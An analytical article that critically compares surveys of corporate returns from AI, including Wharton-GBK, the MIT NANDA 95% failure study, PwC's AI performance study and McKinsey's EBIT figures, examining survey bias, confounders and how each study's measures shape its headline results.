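Including growth in the calculation captures a real benefit at some companies, but at others it can make the return too high. *Most marketers say AI works. Few can prove it* (von Hoffman, 2026) traces the problem to weak baselines and measures of success that teams set before launch. A baseline is a record of how things stood before the AI arrived. A company that starts counting revenue only after it installs a system can easily credit the AI with sales growth that would have happened anyway.

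### One person reports both the measure and the result

Each respondent apparently reported both how their company measures AI and how strong its returns from AI are. People who are more positive about AI may be more likely both to say that it helps the business grow and to call its returns strong. That would link the two answers even if the companies were identical.

Korst and Puntoni found that in 2025, 87% of vice presidents and above agreed that AI helps increase revenue, compared with 80% of managers and directors. The senior group was also 18 percentage points more likely to report significantly positive returns. Senior leaders may know more about revenue, but they were also 7 points more likely to say that AI reduces costs (85% against 78%), so at least some of the difference may be general optimism.

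People's beliefs about their results can affect how they describe what they did. In *Attribution of the "Causes" of Performance*, Staw (1975) asked groups of students to forecast a company's sales and earnings from its financial data, then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and others that they had done badly. Groups told they had done well gave more favourable accounts of how they had worked, including their communication and motivation. Researchers often call this a halo effect. Similarly, a director who believes AI has succeeded may remember the company as having judged AI by growth, even if it only mentioned revenue in a presentation.

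Other research is more favourable to managers' judgements. Wall, Michie, Patterson and colleagues (2004), in *On the Validity of Subjective Measures of Company Performance*, compared managers' ratings of their companies with figures from company accounts. The two tended to agree, though far from perfectly, and had similar relationships with the management practices studied. Self-reporting alone is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the Wharton-GBK answers.

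But rating a company is probably much easier than rating its AI. Senior managers regularly see the company's sales and profit, so they can tell when they have been too optimistic. The accounts usually have no line for what AI earned. A respondent who has to rely on what colleagues say may repeat the views of the people who run the AI projects. The large differences between executives and workers in the Asana survey, reported by Human Resources Director, also suggest that much depends on who answers.

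If this explanation is important, the gap should shrink when one person reports what the company measures and someone else reports the return. It should shrink further if the return comes from financial records. The researchers could try the first test by surveying two people at each company, perhaps a department head and a finance manager, without telling either what the other said.

### Checking the Chief AI Officer result

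The averages that helped estimate the size of the growth group can also test the study's result on Chief AI Officers. Business Wire uses only the phrase "stronger ROI" to describe the difference between 58% with a designated officer and 24% with an existing executive, but the figures almost certainly refer to strong returns. Both are far below the 80% of leaders who report any positive return. If they measured any positive return, the rate among all other leaders would have to be well above 80% to produce that average.

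With an average of 28%, at most 48% of leaders' companies can have a designated officer, well below the 60% of companies with a Chief AI Officer in 2025. Korst and Puntoni's breakdown confirms that the definitions differ. Their 60% combines the 26% of companies with a newly designated position and the 34% that had given the responsibility to someone in an existing role. Only the first group corresponds to the 58%.

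The 2025 proportions fit the 2026 results quite well. If 26% of leaders have a designated officer and 34% have an existing executive in charge, those groups contribute about 15 and 8 points to the 28% average. The remaining 5 points must come from the other 40% of leaders, so about 12% of them report strong returns. The proportions may have changed since 2025, but they suggest the group with a designated officer contains around 200 leaders. The sampling error for a group that size is about 7 points either way, so chance can't explain a 34-point difference.

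The estimates also rise from 12% at companies with nobody in the role to 24% where an existing executive has the role and 58% where there is a designated officer. We would expect this if the officer helps, but also if companies create the post once AI has become important to them. In 2025, 17% of respondents said their company planned to hire for a new position, and 14% said it planned to add the job to an existing role. Many companies without an officer were therefore at an earlier stage and hadn't necessarily decided against having one.

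Company size is a less convincing explanation. In 2025, smaller enterprises were more likely to report strong returns and to have a newly designated officer, but they were also more likely to have given the job to an existing executive. If only size mattered, the 2025 figures imply that about 36% of companies with either arrangement would have reported strong returns. Something else must explain the difference, and the survey can't distinguish the effect of the officer's own work from that of the company's earlier success or commitment to AI.

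### The case for the authors' reading

The best argument that measuring growth helps is that efficiency measures can miss the point where a gain is lost. For example, Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Producing More Software. Why Isn't It Being Used?* (2026) reports that AI makes software development much faster, but that human bottlenecks stop many of the gains from reaching customers. A company that counts code written per week will record a great success, while a company that counts sales of new features will notice the problem and can hire more people to test and release them.

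Gains of this kind often seem not to show up in profit. *80% of employees feel more productive from AI* (Loran, 2026) contrasts that 80% with the 37% of companies that see AI's effect in profit. The two figures measure different things, and a company can have very productive employees without all of them having become more productive. Still, a company that asks only whether work is faster is unlikely to find out whether AI is affecting its profit.

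IBM also found that the more successful AI chiefs in its study do what the steering explanation requires. Executives in the group it calls "high-impact" report that 63% of AI projects deliver measurable business outcomes, compared with 43% for the others. Of the high-impact group, 94% use business outcomes to decide which projects get more money and staff. When projects fail to deliver, 96% stop them or cut them back, even if a senior executive sponsors them, compared with 46% of the others. And 95% reinvest productivity gains in higher-value work, compared with 44% of the others.

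This comparison usefully supports the idea that companies do better when results determine spending. It supports growth measures in particular less strongly, because lower costs are also a business outcome. IBM also appears to have selected the high-impact group for its strong results, and the same executives reported both their methods and their success. Reverse causation and optimism could therefore affect this comparison as they could the Wharton-GBK one.

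Survey errors could make the 22-point gap either too small or too large. If some respondents don't know how their company measures AI and answer more or less at random, the two groups will look more alike than they are. For example, if 15% of the people in each group really belong in the other, the true gap between companies that measure growth and companies that don't would be about 31 points. But if respondents guess in a way that flatters their company, the measured gap would be too large.

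The advice can be worthwhile even if measuring growth causes only part of the 22-point gap. If it causes a third, a company that now measures only efficiency could raise its chance of strong returns from 13% to about 20% by measuring growth. That would justify some analysts' time, provided the company is willing to move money in response to the results. A third is only an illustration, and the survey is also compatible with no effect. Randomized trials that vary how companies measure AI could estimate the effect much better than another similar survey.

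The advice makes more sense for some departments than others. A sales team that counts only the hours its AI saves is probably missing the main benefit. For a support team like Airbnb's, cost per booking is already close to what the company wants to know, and a revenue target might lead staff to try to sell to people who only wanted help with a refund.

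## The earlier Wharton-GBK surveys and the MIT study that contradicted them

The Wharton-GBK researchers first asked about returns in 2025 and published no comparison of growth and efficiency measures until 2026, so no earlier wave can confirm the 35% and 13% figures. The earlier waves do help show how reliable leaders' statements about returns are. In August 2025, an MIT study became famous for its claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had brought no measurable return. Two months later, Korst and Puntoni reported that about three in four leaders saw a positive return.

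### From use to returns

The Wharton-GBK survey in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, focused mainly on who used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Of the 672 senior decision-makers surveyed, 37% used it for work at least once a week. That share rose to 72% in 2024 and 82% in 2025.

The researchers reworded the question in 2024, which may account for some of the 35-point jump that year. *Growing Up* (Korst, Puntoni and Purk, 2024) also found that spending on generative AI had grown by 130% since 2023, but the researchers had reworded the budget question too. The 10-point rise in 2025 is more reliable because the wording stayed the same. It came from larger companies. Weekly use rose from 48% to 70% at companies with revenue of $2bn or more and stayed at about 80% at those under $250m.

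By then weekly use had little room left to rise, and it had never been a good measure of value, since a lawyer who has a chatbot tidy one email a week counts as a weekly user. In 2024 the researchers came closer to measuring value by asking how well generative AI performed particular tasks. On average, 58% of those using it for a task rated it "great", but a tool can do a task well and still cost more than the task is worth. Most leaders that year expected their budgets to grow by no more than 10% over the following two to five years. Korst and colleagues thought this might be because companies were still looking for a return on what they had already spent.

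### What leaders reported about returns in 2025

In 2025, 801 decision-makers at large companies completed the questionnaire. Of these, 372 were vice presidents or above and 429 were managers or directors.

Of these leaders, 72% said their organisation formally measured the ROI of generative AI. That figure includes only the two answers that described the most thorough measurement. The follow-up question about specific measures was put to 748 people, or 93% of the sample, so about another fifth measured returns less formally.

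Employee engagement or productivity was the most common measure, chosen by 47% of those 748 people. The questionnaire gave "clicks" and "hours used" as examples. Clicks show that people use a tool, so some of these companies may have been tracking much the same thing as the 2023 survey and calling it ROI. Profit or loss from generative AI came next at 46%, or about 344 people, who made up 43% of the whole sample. Since 74% of the sample reported a positive return, at least 31% reported one without saying that their organisation tracked profit or loss from the technology.

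The 74% consists of 35% of leaders who chose "significantly positive" and 39% who chose a weaker positive answer. This 35% covers all leaders in 2025 and is a different figure from the 35% for growth measurers in 2026. Only 3% reported a negative return, while 9% were neutral and 12% thought it was too early to tell.

Positive returns were most common in technology and telecoms (88%), followed by banking and professional services (both about 83%), manufacturing (75%) and retail (54%). By company size, the share was 76% at companies with under $250m in revenue, 80% in the middle group and 57% at those with $2bn or more.

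Much of the shortfall at the largest companies comes from undecided respondents. A quarter of respondents at these companies said it was too early to tell, compared with about a tenth elsewhere. Excluding undecided respondents, 80% at the largest companies were positive, compared with 84% at the smallest and 89% in the middle group. The same adjustment puts retail at 68% and technology at 96%, so retailers' results were weaker even among respondents who had reached a judgment.

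Leaders at the largest companies were also less likely to report formal measurement of ROI (59%, compared with 74% in each of the smaller groups). The companies that measured more also reported better returns, which is consistent with the advice to measure more. But being at an early stage would also produce both results, because a company can hardly measure the return on a system it is still piloting, or report a positive one. This is a real example of the kind of confounder that could lie behind the 2026 headline.

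### The MIT study and where its 95% came from

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, July 2025) came from Project NANDA, a group with roots at MIT that develops technical standards for AI agents to find and work with one another. Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

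The study reached a wide audience on 18 August, when Estrada (2025) wrote in the Fortune article *MIT report* that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. Technology shares fell that week. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, listed the study as one supposed reason, alongside OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark about an AI bubble.

Challapally and colleagues write in their summary that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on $30–40 billion of investment. The closest they come to supporting this is a chart showing how far organisations got with two kinds of tool.

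| Kind of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Built for a particular task, such as reviewing contracts | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% appears to be everyone outside the 5% in the bottom right corner.

The study defines success in two ways. Next to the chart, a task-specific tool is successful if users or executives credit it with a "marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L impact" (P&L is profit and loss). In the appendix, a tool is successful if it is in use beyond the pilot stage and has measurable performance indicators, with ROI measured six months after the pilot. A contract tool that saves lawyers hours every week would meet only the first definition if nobody recorded its effects.

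### The criticisms

Kevin Werbach, a professor of legal studies and business ethics at Wharton, found no support for the 95% figure anywhere in the MIT report. Werbach (2025), in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, points out that a tool without a marked and sustained effect may still have a small one, so "unsuccessful" doesn't mean "zero return". The interviewers' list of questions included one about measurable ROI, but Challapally and colleagues published no tally of the answers. Werbach wanted them to release the data or retract the report. He works at the school behind the rival survey, but anyone can check his points against the report, and they are accurate.

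The choice of denominator is just as serious a problem. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, objected that 80% of the organisations had never piloted a task-specific tool, so it makes little sense to say they failed with one. The same chart gives very different success rates depending on whom one counts:

| Successful with | Out of organisations that | Success rate |
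|---|---|---|
| A task-specific tool | Took part in the study | 5% |
| A task-specific tool | Investigated one | 8% |
| A task-specific tool | Piloted one | 25% |
| A general-purpose tool | Took part in the study | 40% |
| A general-purpose tool | Piloted one | 80% |

The numbers behind the chart are also very small. Challapally and colleagues attribute it to individual interviews but don't give the number for each bar. If it covers all 52 organisations, 5% is two or three of them, and three successes out of 52 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 16%. Only about ten organisations would have piloted a task-specific tool, and three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 11% to 60%.

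Another of the study's results is hard to reconcile with the chart. Tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33%. Any mix of the two would give at least 33%, which is more than the 25% in the chart and far more than 5%. Deployment may be easier to achieve than success. The two percentages may also be shares of all deployments, as the heading of one table suggests, in which case they aren't success rates.

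The time limit counted against large companies in particular. Challapally and colleagues found that these companies took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full implementation. If the six months before measuring ROI began only after full implementation, a pilot had to start by about March 2024 to have a result by June 2025. A pilot that started later would usually count as unsuccessful, however well it was going. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that six months may be too short and may understate success.

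NANDA also had a stake in the result. The study blames failures largely on tools that don't learn or remember, and it names NANDA's own technology among the frameworks that will help to fix this. Kahn noted the incentive but saw no indication that the group had skewed its results. Raynovich wondered whether the study was a marketing exercise. His own evidence against the 95% figure is a collection of more than 130 company case studies reporting gains. It isn't much better, since he admits that the collection favours successes.

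Many specialised AI tools probably do stall before they make much difference, but that is a much weaker claim than saying 95% of companies got nothing. Kahn cites a 2023 finding by the consulting firm Capgemini that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and a 2025 finding by S&P Global that companies had abandoned 42% of their generative AI pilots. BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) adds that even some critics thought the study had captured a common feeling among companies' AI teams that the expected returns hadn't arrived.

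### How one study found 74% success and the other 95% failure

The Wharton-GBK questionnaire went out just as the MIT research ended, so timing can't explain the disagreement. Sampling error can't either, even though the MIT study included only 52 interviews.

The choice of respondents probably explains a little of the disagreement. Wharton-GBK surveyed only managers and executives at large companies, while the MIT researchers also interviewed people who used the tools day to day and included mid-sized companies. Senior people are more positive about AI, but the difference between vice presidents and managers in 2025 was only 12 percentage points.

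The unit of analysis matters much more. Korst and Puntoni asked each respondent about the return on all of their organisation's generative AI, whereas most press coverage of the MIT study was about pilots. Suppose a company runs 20 pilots at $50,000 each. Nineteen earn nothing and one earns $1.5m. The company has spent $1m, so its ROI is 50%, yet 95% of its pilots have failed. If every company were like this one, an accurate survey of companies would find 100% success and an accurate survey of pilots would find 95% failure.

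This reconciles the Wharton-GBK result with the newspaper headlines, but not with the MIT study's own summary, which applies the 95% to organisations. That conflict arises mainly because the two studies counted different things as returns. Challapally and colleagues set aside general-purpose tools because these mostly help individuals work faster and do little for profit. Korst and Puntoni included them and accepted "major operational improvements" as well as financial gains. A company whose only AI is ChatGPT, and whose staff save time with it, could be a success in the Wharton-GBK study and part of the 95% in the MIT study.

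The MIT chart allows a rough test of this explanation. Between 50% and 70% of organisations had piloted at least one of the two kinds of tool, and between 40% and 45% had implemented one successfully, depending on how many organisations appear in both rows. Across the possible overlaps, between 62% and 90% of the organisations that piloted generative AI implemented at least one kind successfully. The Wharton-GBK figure of 74% falls inside that range, so the two sets of data are much closer than the headlines suggest. However, "successfully implemented" may mean little more than "in regular use" for a chatbot.

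The Wharton-GBK result also looks weaker if strong returns count only when backed by a profit figure. In 2025, 35% of leaders reported significantly positive returns and 43% said their organisation tracked profit or loss from generative AI. The survey figures don't show how far these groups overlap, so the share in both could be anywhere from zero to 35%, a range that includes the MIT study's 5%. Neither study shows how many companies made money from generative AI.

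### Where the MIT study found savings

The MIT study also has some evidence on growth measures, which suggests the opposite of the 2026 headline. The researchers asked executives to divide an imaginary $100 of AI spending among departments. Sales and marketing received the most, at about $50 or $70 (the study gives both figures). Challapally and colleagues attribute this partly to measurement, because a sales team can easily report figures to its board, such as the number of product demonstrations or email response times. A vice president of procurement at a drug company asked how to justify a tool that would neither directly affect revenue nor reduce measurable costs.

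Yet some of the largest savings in the MIT study came from back-office work. Companies saved $2m to $10m a year by ending contracts with outside firms for customer service and document processing, and cut spending on creative agencies by 30%. They also saw gains on the customer side, including a 10% improvement in retention.

This supports the idea that measures influence where companies spend their money, which the steering explanation for the 22-point gap requires. But it also suggests that growth measures can steer money away from better projects. The danger is probably greatest with measures such as the number of demonstrations, which can rise without any extra sales. A company that compared the profit from extra sales with the money saved on outside contracts would be less likely to make this mistake. The evidence is thin, because the budgets were imaginary and the savings came from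 the best performers, but it is a reason to keep efficiency measures when adding growth ones.

### What can be compared between 2025 and 2026

The share of leaders reporting positive returns rose from 74% to 80% in 2026, while the share choosing the most favourable answer fell.

| Leaders' answers on returns | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest positive answer | 35% | 28% |
| Weaker positive answer | 39% | 52% |
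| No positive return reported | 26% | 20% |

With about 800 leaders in each wave, chance would usually move these comparisons by no more than 4 or 5 points, so the 6-point rise and 7-point fall are probably not just noise. A change in seniority is unlikely to have caused them, because vice presidents and above made up 46% of the 2025 sample and, by the earlier estimate, about 47% of the leaders in 2026.

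Changes in wording could explain the shift in answers. The 2025 questions asked about "Gen AI", while the published 2026 results refer to "AI". If the questionnaire changed in the same way, leaders in 2026 may have included older systems, such as fraud detection or demand forecasting. Many of these have had years to pay for themselves, so including them could increase the number of modestly positive answers even if generative AI had not improved. The top answer also changed from "significantly positive" to "strongly positive", which some people may find harder to agree with.

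There may also have been a real change. Some companies that found it too early to judge in 2025 could have begun to see modest returns, while others may have moved from the easiest uses of AI to harder ones. Leaders' feelings shifted in a similar direction between the two waves, as the share who were sceptical rose from 16% to 25% and the share who were excited fell from 59% to 51%. In 2025, 39% expected significantly positive returns within two to three years, but a year later the share with strong returns had moved further from that figure.

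Other trends are harder to compare across the waves. In 2025, 58% of leaders said their organisations used AI agents, but the researchers derived that figure from open-ended answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 67% in 2026. No earlier wave had a counterpart to the employees surveyed in 2026.

Even figures for the same year can differ between reports. Korst and colleagues reported that 21% of companies had a Chief AI Officer in 2024. A year later, Korst and Puntoni described the 2025 figure of 60% as a rise of 14 points, which implies 46% in 2024. Both 2024 figures seem to come from the same yes answers, about 165 of them, divided by 802 respondents in the first report and by 353 in the second. A reader who compared the published 21% and 60% would conclude that the share had almost tripled in a year.

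## PwC's 2026 study of which companies profit from AI

The closest parallel to the Wharton-GBK headline is a survey by PwC, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms. The survey, published on 13 April 2026, covered 1,217 senior executives in 25 sectors and found that 20% of companies capture 74% of the returns from AI. In *Want ROI from AI?*, PwC advises companies to "go for growth", arguing that the most successful ones use AI to win new business as well as to cut costs.

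All the respondents were directors or above, and they came from six world regions. Of these, 91% were from publicly listed companies and 76% from companies with revenue of at least $1bn. PwC dates the fieldwork to October and November 2025, although PwC Singapore's *PwC Global AI performance study* (2026) gives July to September.

### How PwC calculated the value of AI

PwC calls its measure "AI-driven performance". Executives reported how much revenue AI had brought in, how much it had improved efficiency, and how much it had cut costs. PwC averaged the efficiency and cost answers, combined the result with the revenue answer, and compared the total with the median company in the same sector. If revenue and efficiency have equal weight, which PwC implies but doesn't confirm, the formula is:

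Score = revenue gain + (efficiency gain + cost reduction) ÷ 2 − sector median

For example, a company might credit AI with a revenue gain of 8%, an efficiency gain of 6% and a cost reduction of 4%. Its total is 8 + 5 = 13. If the median total in its sector is 7, its score is 6.

This is more specific than asking whether returns are "strongly positive", but many companies can't calculate such numbers, so some executives probably guessed.

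PwC Ireland's *AI Performance survey April 2026* (2026) describes the 74% as a share of AI's "economic value", but it is not a share of dollars unless PwC weighted the companies by revenue, which it doesn't mention doing. PwC's score uses percentages, so without weighting, a small company counts as much as a large one. Suppose AI brings in 20% of revenue at a $1bn company and 5% at a $50bn company. The smaller company has 80% of the combined percentage points but only about 7% of the money ($200m out of $2.7bn).

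### Two different top fifths

PwC ranked companies in two ways. Its "AI leaders" are the top performers, meaning the fifth of companies with the highest scores. It also ranked companies by "AI fitness", an index of how they manage and use AI. The average scores rise steadily with fitness, with by far the biggest step at the top:

| Fifth of companies, by AI fitness | Average score, in points above or below the sector median |
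|---|---|
| Lowest | −2.6 |
| Second | 0.3 |
| Middle | 4.6 |
| Fourth | 6.4 |
| Highest | 15.7 |

The lower four-fifths of companies average 2.2 points. PwC divides the fittest companies' 15.7 points by this average to get its best-known result, that the fittest companies have 7.2 times the AI-driven performance of the rest.

PwC Singapore instead attributes the 7.2 to the top performers, which is almost certainly a mistake. PwC picked the top performers as the fifth of the sample with the highest scores, so no other fifth can have a higher average. Their ratio must therefore be at least 7.2, and it could equal 7.2 only if the two groups had practically the same scores. The 74% result also suggests a larger ratio, because if 20% of companies have 74% of the returns, they average 11.4 times as much per company as the others.

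The 7.2 is also misleading as a ratio, because a score of zero means the sector median, not zero gain. If the median company's total gain is 10 points, the fittest companies gain 25.7 points and the rest gain 12.2, a ratio of 2.1. If the median is 5, the ratio is 2.9. The gap between the groups is more useful because it is 13.5 points whatever the median is, and it is still large.

The 74% may have the same problem. In the table above, the fittest fifth has 64% of all the points. If the median company's total is 5, adding 5 points back to every company lowers that share to 42%. PwC doesn't say whether it calculated the 74% before or after subtracting the sector medians.

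The score leaves out what companies spend on AI, so it isn't an ROI, despite the report's title. Top performers invest 2.5 times the share of revenue in AI that other companies do. If the fittest companies spend at a similar rate and the median total is 10 points, they get 2.1 times the gain for 2.5 times the money, so each dollar earns them less. A lower median would make their return look better. Anthony Dias, who leads PwC Singapore's AI hub, said that the amount companies spend doesn't distinguish those with the highest returns, which seems to conflict with PwC's own figure.

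### The practices PwC compared

PwC asked about 60 areas of practice and grouped them into nine factors, which add up to the fitness index. It calls six of them foundations: strategy, investment, workforce, data and technology, governance and risk, and innovation. The other three describe how widely a company uses AI, how sophisticated that use is, and how far the company uses AI to profit from "industry convergence", where the boundaries between industries blur. For example, a carmaker might work with a healthcare provider to put sensors in its cars that monitor the driver's health.

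PwC found that, of the nine factors, industry convergence had the strongest link to performance. This is its main evidence for growth, but it doesn't publish how strong the link is, so convergence could be far or barely ahead of the next factor. PwC Ireland adds that convergence came "ahead of efficiency gains alone". That comparison makes little sense, because efficiency gains are part of the performance score, not one of the nine factors.

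The percentages compare top performers with other companies. Except for the figures on reviews, they show the share of executives who answered "to a large extent" or "to a very large extent".

| Practice or result | Top performers | Others | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has transformed the business model | 59% | 23% | 2.6 |
| Keeps a central catalogue of reusable AI components | 51% | 21% | 2.4 |
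| Employees trust AI's insights and act on them | 60% | 29% | 2.1 |
| Uses AI to spot new places where customers will spend | 60% | 33% | 1.8 |
| Uses AI to create new value through data | 63% | 41% | 1.5 |
| Can move money and staff to better AI projects | 68% | 51% | 1.3 |
| Reviews AI projects at least monthly to decide which to end | 28% | 21% | 1.3 |

The most direct question about growth produced one of the smallest differences between top performers and other companies. PwC's *Decoding ROI from AI* reports that top performers are only 1.2 times as likely as others to use AI to drive revenue, but it doesn't give the two percentages behind that ratio. If 80% of other companies use AI for revenue, then 96% of top performers do, and the ratio couldn't have been higher than 1.25. If only 40% of others do, then 48% of top performers do, and most top performers are not pursuing revenue with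 AI. In both cases, seeking revenue with AI doesn't distinguish top performers very well, either because most companies already do it or because it has little to do with a high score.

The differences are bigger in more ambitious kinds of growth. Top performers are three times as likely to use AI to collaborate with companies in other sectors, and twice as likely to use it to compete in those sectors. These activities may increase profits, or they may be available mainly to companies whose AI already works well. For example, a carmaker with disorganized data is unlikely to build a health service with a hospital.

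PwC surveyed each company once and compared companies that use AI more with companies that use it less, so confounders and reverse causation are as much of a problem as in the Wharton-GBK study. Yet PwC often describes its results as if it had watched companies change. It reports that companies with strong foundations see nearly double the improvement in performance when they increase their AI use, and that an underperforming company should see double the payoff once it adopts the right practices.

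### Adjustments for industry and size

PwC compares each company with its sector's median, so it adjusts for industry more than Wharton and GBK did in their published comparison. A bank doesn't get a high score merely because banks in general do well from AI. The adjustment is rough, though, because the study has only about 49 companies per sector on average (1,217 companies in 25 sectors).

Subtracting the median also leaves differences in spread. Some software companies sell AI products and may get half their revenue from AI, while others sell none. Subtracting the same median from all of them keeps the gap between them, so sellers of AI could make up much of the top fifth. Their success would be a poor guide for a company that only buys AI.

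PwC doesn't describe any adjustment for company size. A new AI product that earns $20m adds 10% to a $200m company's revenue but 0.2% to a $10bn company's, so a single success can lift a smaller company much further up the ranking. Most companies in the sample are large, which limits this problem, but "$1bn or more" still covers a wide range of sizes.

### How much of the result is built in

A score that includes revenue will tend to favour companies that seek revenue, even if they don't make more profit from AI. Take two invented companies, each with $100m of revenue and $90m of costs:

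| | Uses AI for growth | Uses AI for efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Reported gain | 10% more revenue | 5% better efficiency and 5% lower costs |
| Total before subtracting the sector median | 10 | 5 |
| Extra profit | $3.0m, at a 30% margin | $4.5m |

The growth company earns only two-thirds as much profit as the efficiency company, but its total is twice as high because PwC's formula counts revenue in full. If enough companies resemble these two, the top fifth will contain mostly growth companies, and growth will appear to separate the winners from the rest even though efficiency earns more.

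The questions about industry convergence add to the problem. PwC asked how far companies use AI to "create new value through data" and to "unlock new value" by working across sectors. An executive whose AI has brought in revenue will naturally agree, and the same revenue raises the company's score, so the executive reports one success twice. The same applies to the 59% of top performers who say that AI has transformed their business model, which is more a result of using AI than a way of using it.

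However, the formula can't explain every difference. Top performers are also ahead on practices with no obvious connection to revenue, such as role-based training (62% against 36%) and documented rules for responsible AI (64% against 39%). A score tilted towards revenue wouldn't produce those differences by itself. They may reflect better management in general, or executives who think well of their company and agree with most favourable statements about it. The ratio of 1.2 for using AI to drive revenue is also smaller than we would expect if the formula were selecting revenue seekers for the top fifth, unless nearly all companies seek revenue.

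PwC could settle much of this with the answers it already has, because it asked about revenue, efficiency and costs separately. It could rank companies by cost reduction alone and check whether those that pursue growth still rank higher. If they did, counting revenue would not explain the result.

### What PwC sells

PwC has a larger commercial interest in its conclusion than GBK has in the Wharton-GBK headline. It sells advice on AI, and helping a company rebuild its business model is a much bigger job than helping it choose a chatbot. *Decoding ROI from AI* follows several of its findings with an invitation to "get in touch with PwC", and the firm's global chief commercial officer is one of the full report's three authors. This is a reason to be wary of the choice to publicise a ratio of 7.2 instead of a gap of 13.5 points, though it doesn't mean that the survey answers are wrong.

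Six of the seven company examples in the report are PwC's own projects, and most of their results are efficiency gains. The hotel group Wyndham cut by 94% the time it takes to review changes to its brand standards. Southwest Airlines cut the time it needed to plan the replacement of an old staff-leave system from ten weeks to five. An unnamed retailer comes closest to a growth result, with 15% higher conversions, meaning that more of the people its marketing reached bought something or took another intended step. None of the seven examples includes a figure for revenue that AI has already brought in.

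### Pursuing growth and measuring it

PwC compared companies by what they use AI for, while Wharton and GBK compared respondents by whether they were "measuring AI against growth outcomes", as Business Wire puts it. Companies that use AI for growth often measure it by growth too, but a company can do either without the other.

| | Measures growth | Measures only efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues growth with AI | A bank launches an AI adviser to attract customers and counts the new accounts | The bank launches the same adviser but counts only the staff hours it saves |
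| Pursues only efficiency with AI | A company installs AI to answer enquiries faster, then checks whether more customers stay | The company installs the same system and counts only the time per enquiry |

The seventh example in PwC's report shows that a company can pursue growth with AI even when the published results don't measure that growth. The example doesn't mention any work by PwC. The tractor maker John Deere sells an AI sprayer that finds weeds with cameras and applies herbicide only where it is needed. PwC presents this as a move towards regular income from services, so Deere is clearly pursuing growth. But the published results are that farmers used the sprayer on more than a million acres in 2024 and cut their herbicide use by an average of 59%. Those results measure savings for Deere's customers, not what Deere earned.

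PwC used different questions and a more international sample, and it adjusted for industry, so the link between growth and good results from AI is unlikely to be a quirk of the Wharton-GBK questionnaire. But the agreement between the studies is weaker support than it looks. In both, one person at each company probably described both its methods and its success, and a company could look more successful by counting revenue. These shared weaknesses are likely to produce the same errors in both studies.

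PwC's result could count against the advice to measure growth. If pursuing growth improves returns, and companies that pursue growth usually measure it, then pursuing growth confounds the Wharton-GBK comparison. Suppose pursuing growth raises the chance of strong returns by 30 percentage points and is 50 points more common among companies that measure growth. It would then account for 15 points of the 22-point gap between 35% and 13%, even if measurement had no effect.

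Top performers in PwC's study are 80% more likely than others to systematically track the business impact of their AI projects. This is the study's most direct evidence on measurement, but like IBM's results, it supports measuring outcomes in general more than measuring growth specifically.

The evidence also gives only modest support to the idea that measurement works by helping companies move money to better projects. Top performers are just 1.3 times as likely to be able to move money and staff between AI projects, and 1.3 times as likely to review them at least monthly to decide which to end. The second figure may understate the difference because it doesn't count companies that hold these reviews every quarter. In IBM's study, the more successful AI chiefs were about twice as likely as the others to stop or cut back failing projects.

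A survey covering both why companies use AI and what they measure could separate the two explanations. Among companies that use AI to pursue growth, researchers could compare the returns of those that measure growth with the returns of those that don't. If the returns were the same, a company that now uses AI only to save time would gain more from finding a new use for it than from starting to measure revenue.

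## McKinsey's surveys of AI and company profits

PwC's score counts new revenue in full, whereas the consulting firm McKinsey asks about earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), a measure of operating profit that subtracts the costs of earning that revenue. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with at least some of their organisation's EBIT, compared with 39% in 2025.

### Who answered and what McKinsey asked

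The 2025 figure comes from *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 figure comes from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Both surveys covered a wide range of industries, company sizes and job levels.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the survey | 25 June to 29 July 2025 | 4 May to 8 June 2026 |
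| Respondents | 1,993 | 1,719 |
| Countries | 105 | 97 |
| Work for organisations with over $1bn in revenue | 38% | 36% |
| Credit AI with some EBIT | 39% | 37% |

McKinsey weights the answers by each country's contribution to world GDP. With samples of this size, chance could easily move the EBIT figure by 3 points between years, so the fall from 39% to 37% means little. The share of companies scaling AI across the whole organisation rose from 38% to 44% in 2026, without a matching rise in the share that saw a profit.

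McKinsey recruits volunteers for its survey panel, who answer online in English and see some results before publication. They don't have to name their employer, so McKinsey can't routinely compare their answers with company accounts.

McKinsey (2026) treats its questionnaires as confidential, so the exact wording of the EBIT question isn't public. The best clue is in an earlier edition, based on fieldwork in July 2024. *The state of AI* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17% of respondents attributed 5% or more of their organisation's EBIT over the previous 12 months to generative AI. Respondents therefore seem to estimate a share of one year's operating profit, but it is unclear whether they subtract the cost of the AI.

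### Why profit is a harder test than "positive returns"

A manager at the customer-service company from the earlier example could honestly report a positive return, because the estimated value of the saved hours exceeded the cost of the AI. But the company turned only half of those hours into money, so its EBIT would fall by $0.4m without any gain from customers.

An EBIT question also covers the whole company. In 2025, McKinsey asked about the effects of individual uses of AI and then combined the answers for each department. Of the respondents using AI in marketing and sales, 67% reported higher revenue from it. In 2026, McKinsey asked about the department as a whole, and the share was 37% (the same as the EBIT figure, by coincidence). Some of the fall may be real, but a drop of 30 points in a year when AI use grew is more likely to come from the change of question. A respondent with one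 successful chatbot can report a gain from that use, but the effect may be too small to notice across a department, let alone a company.

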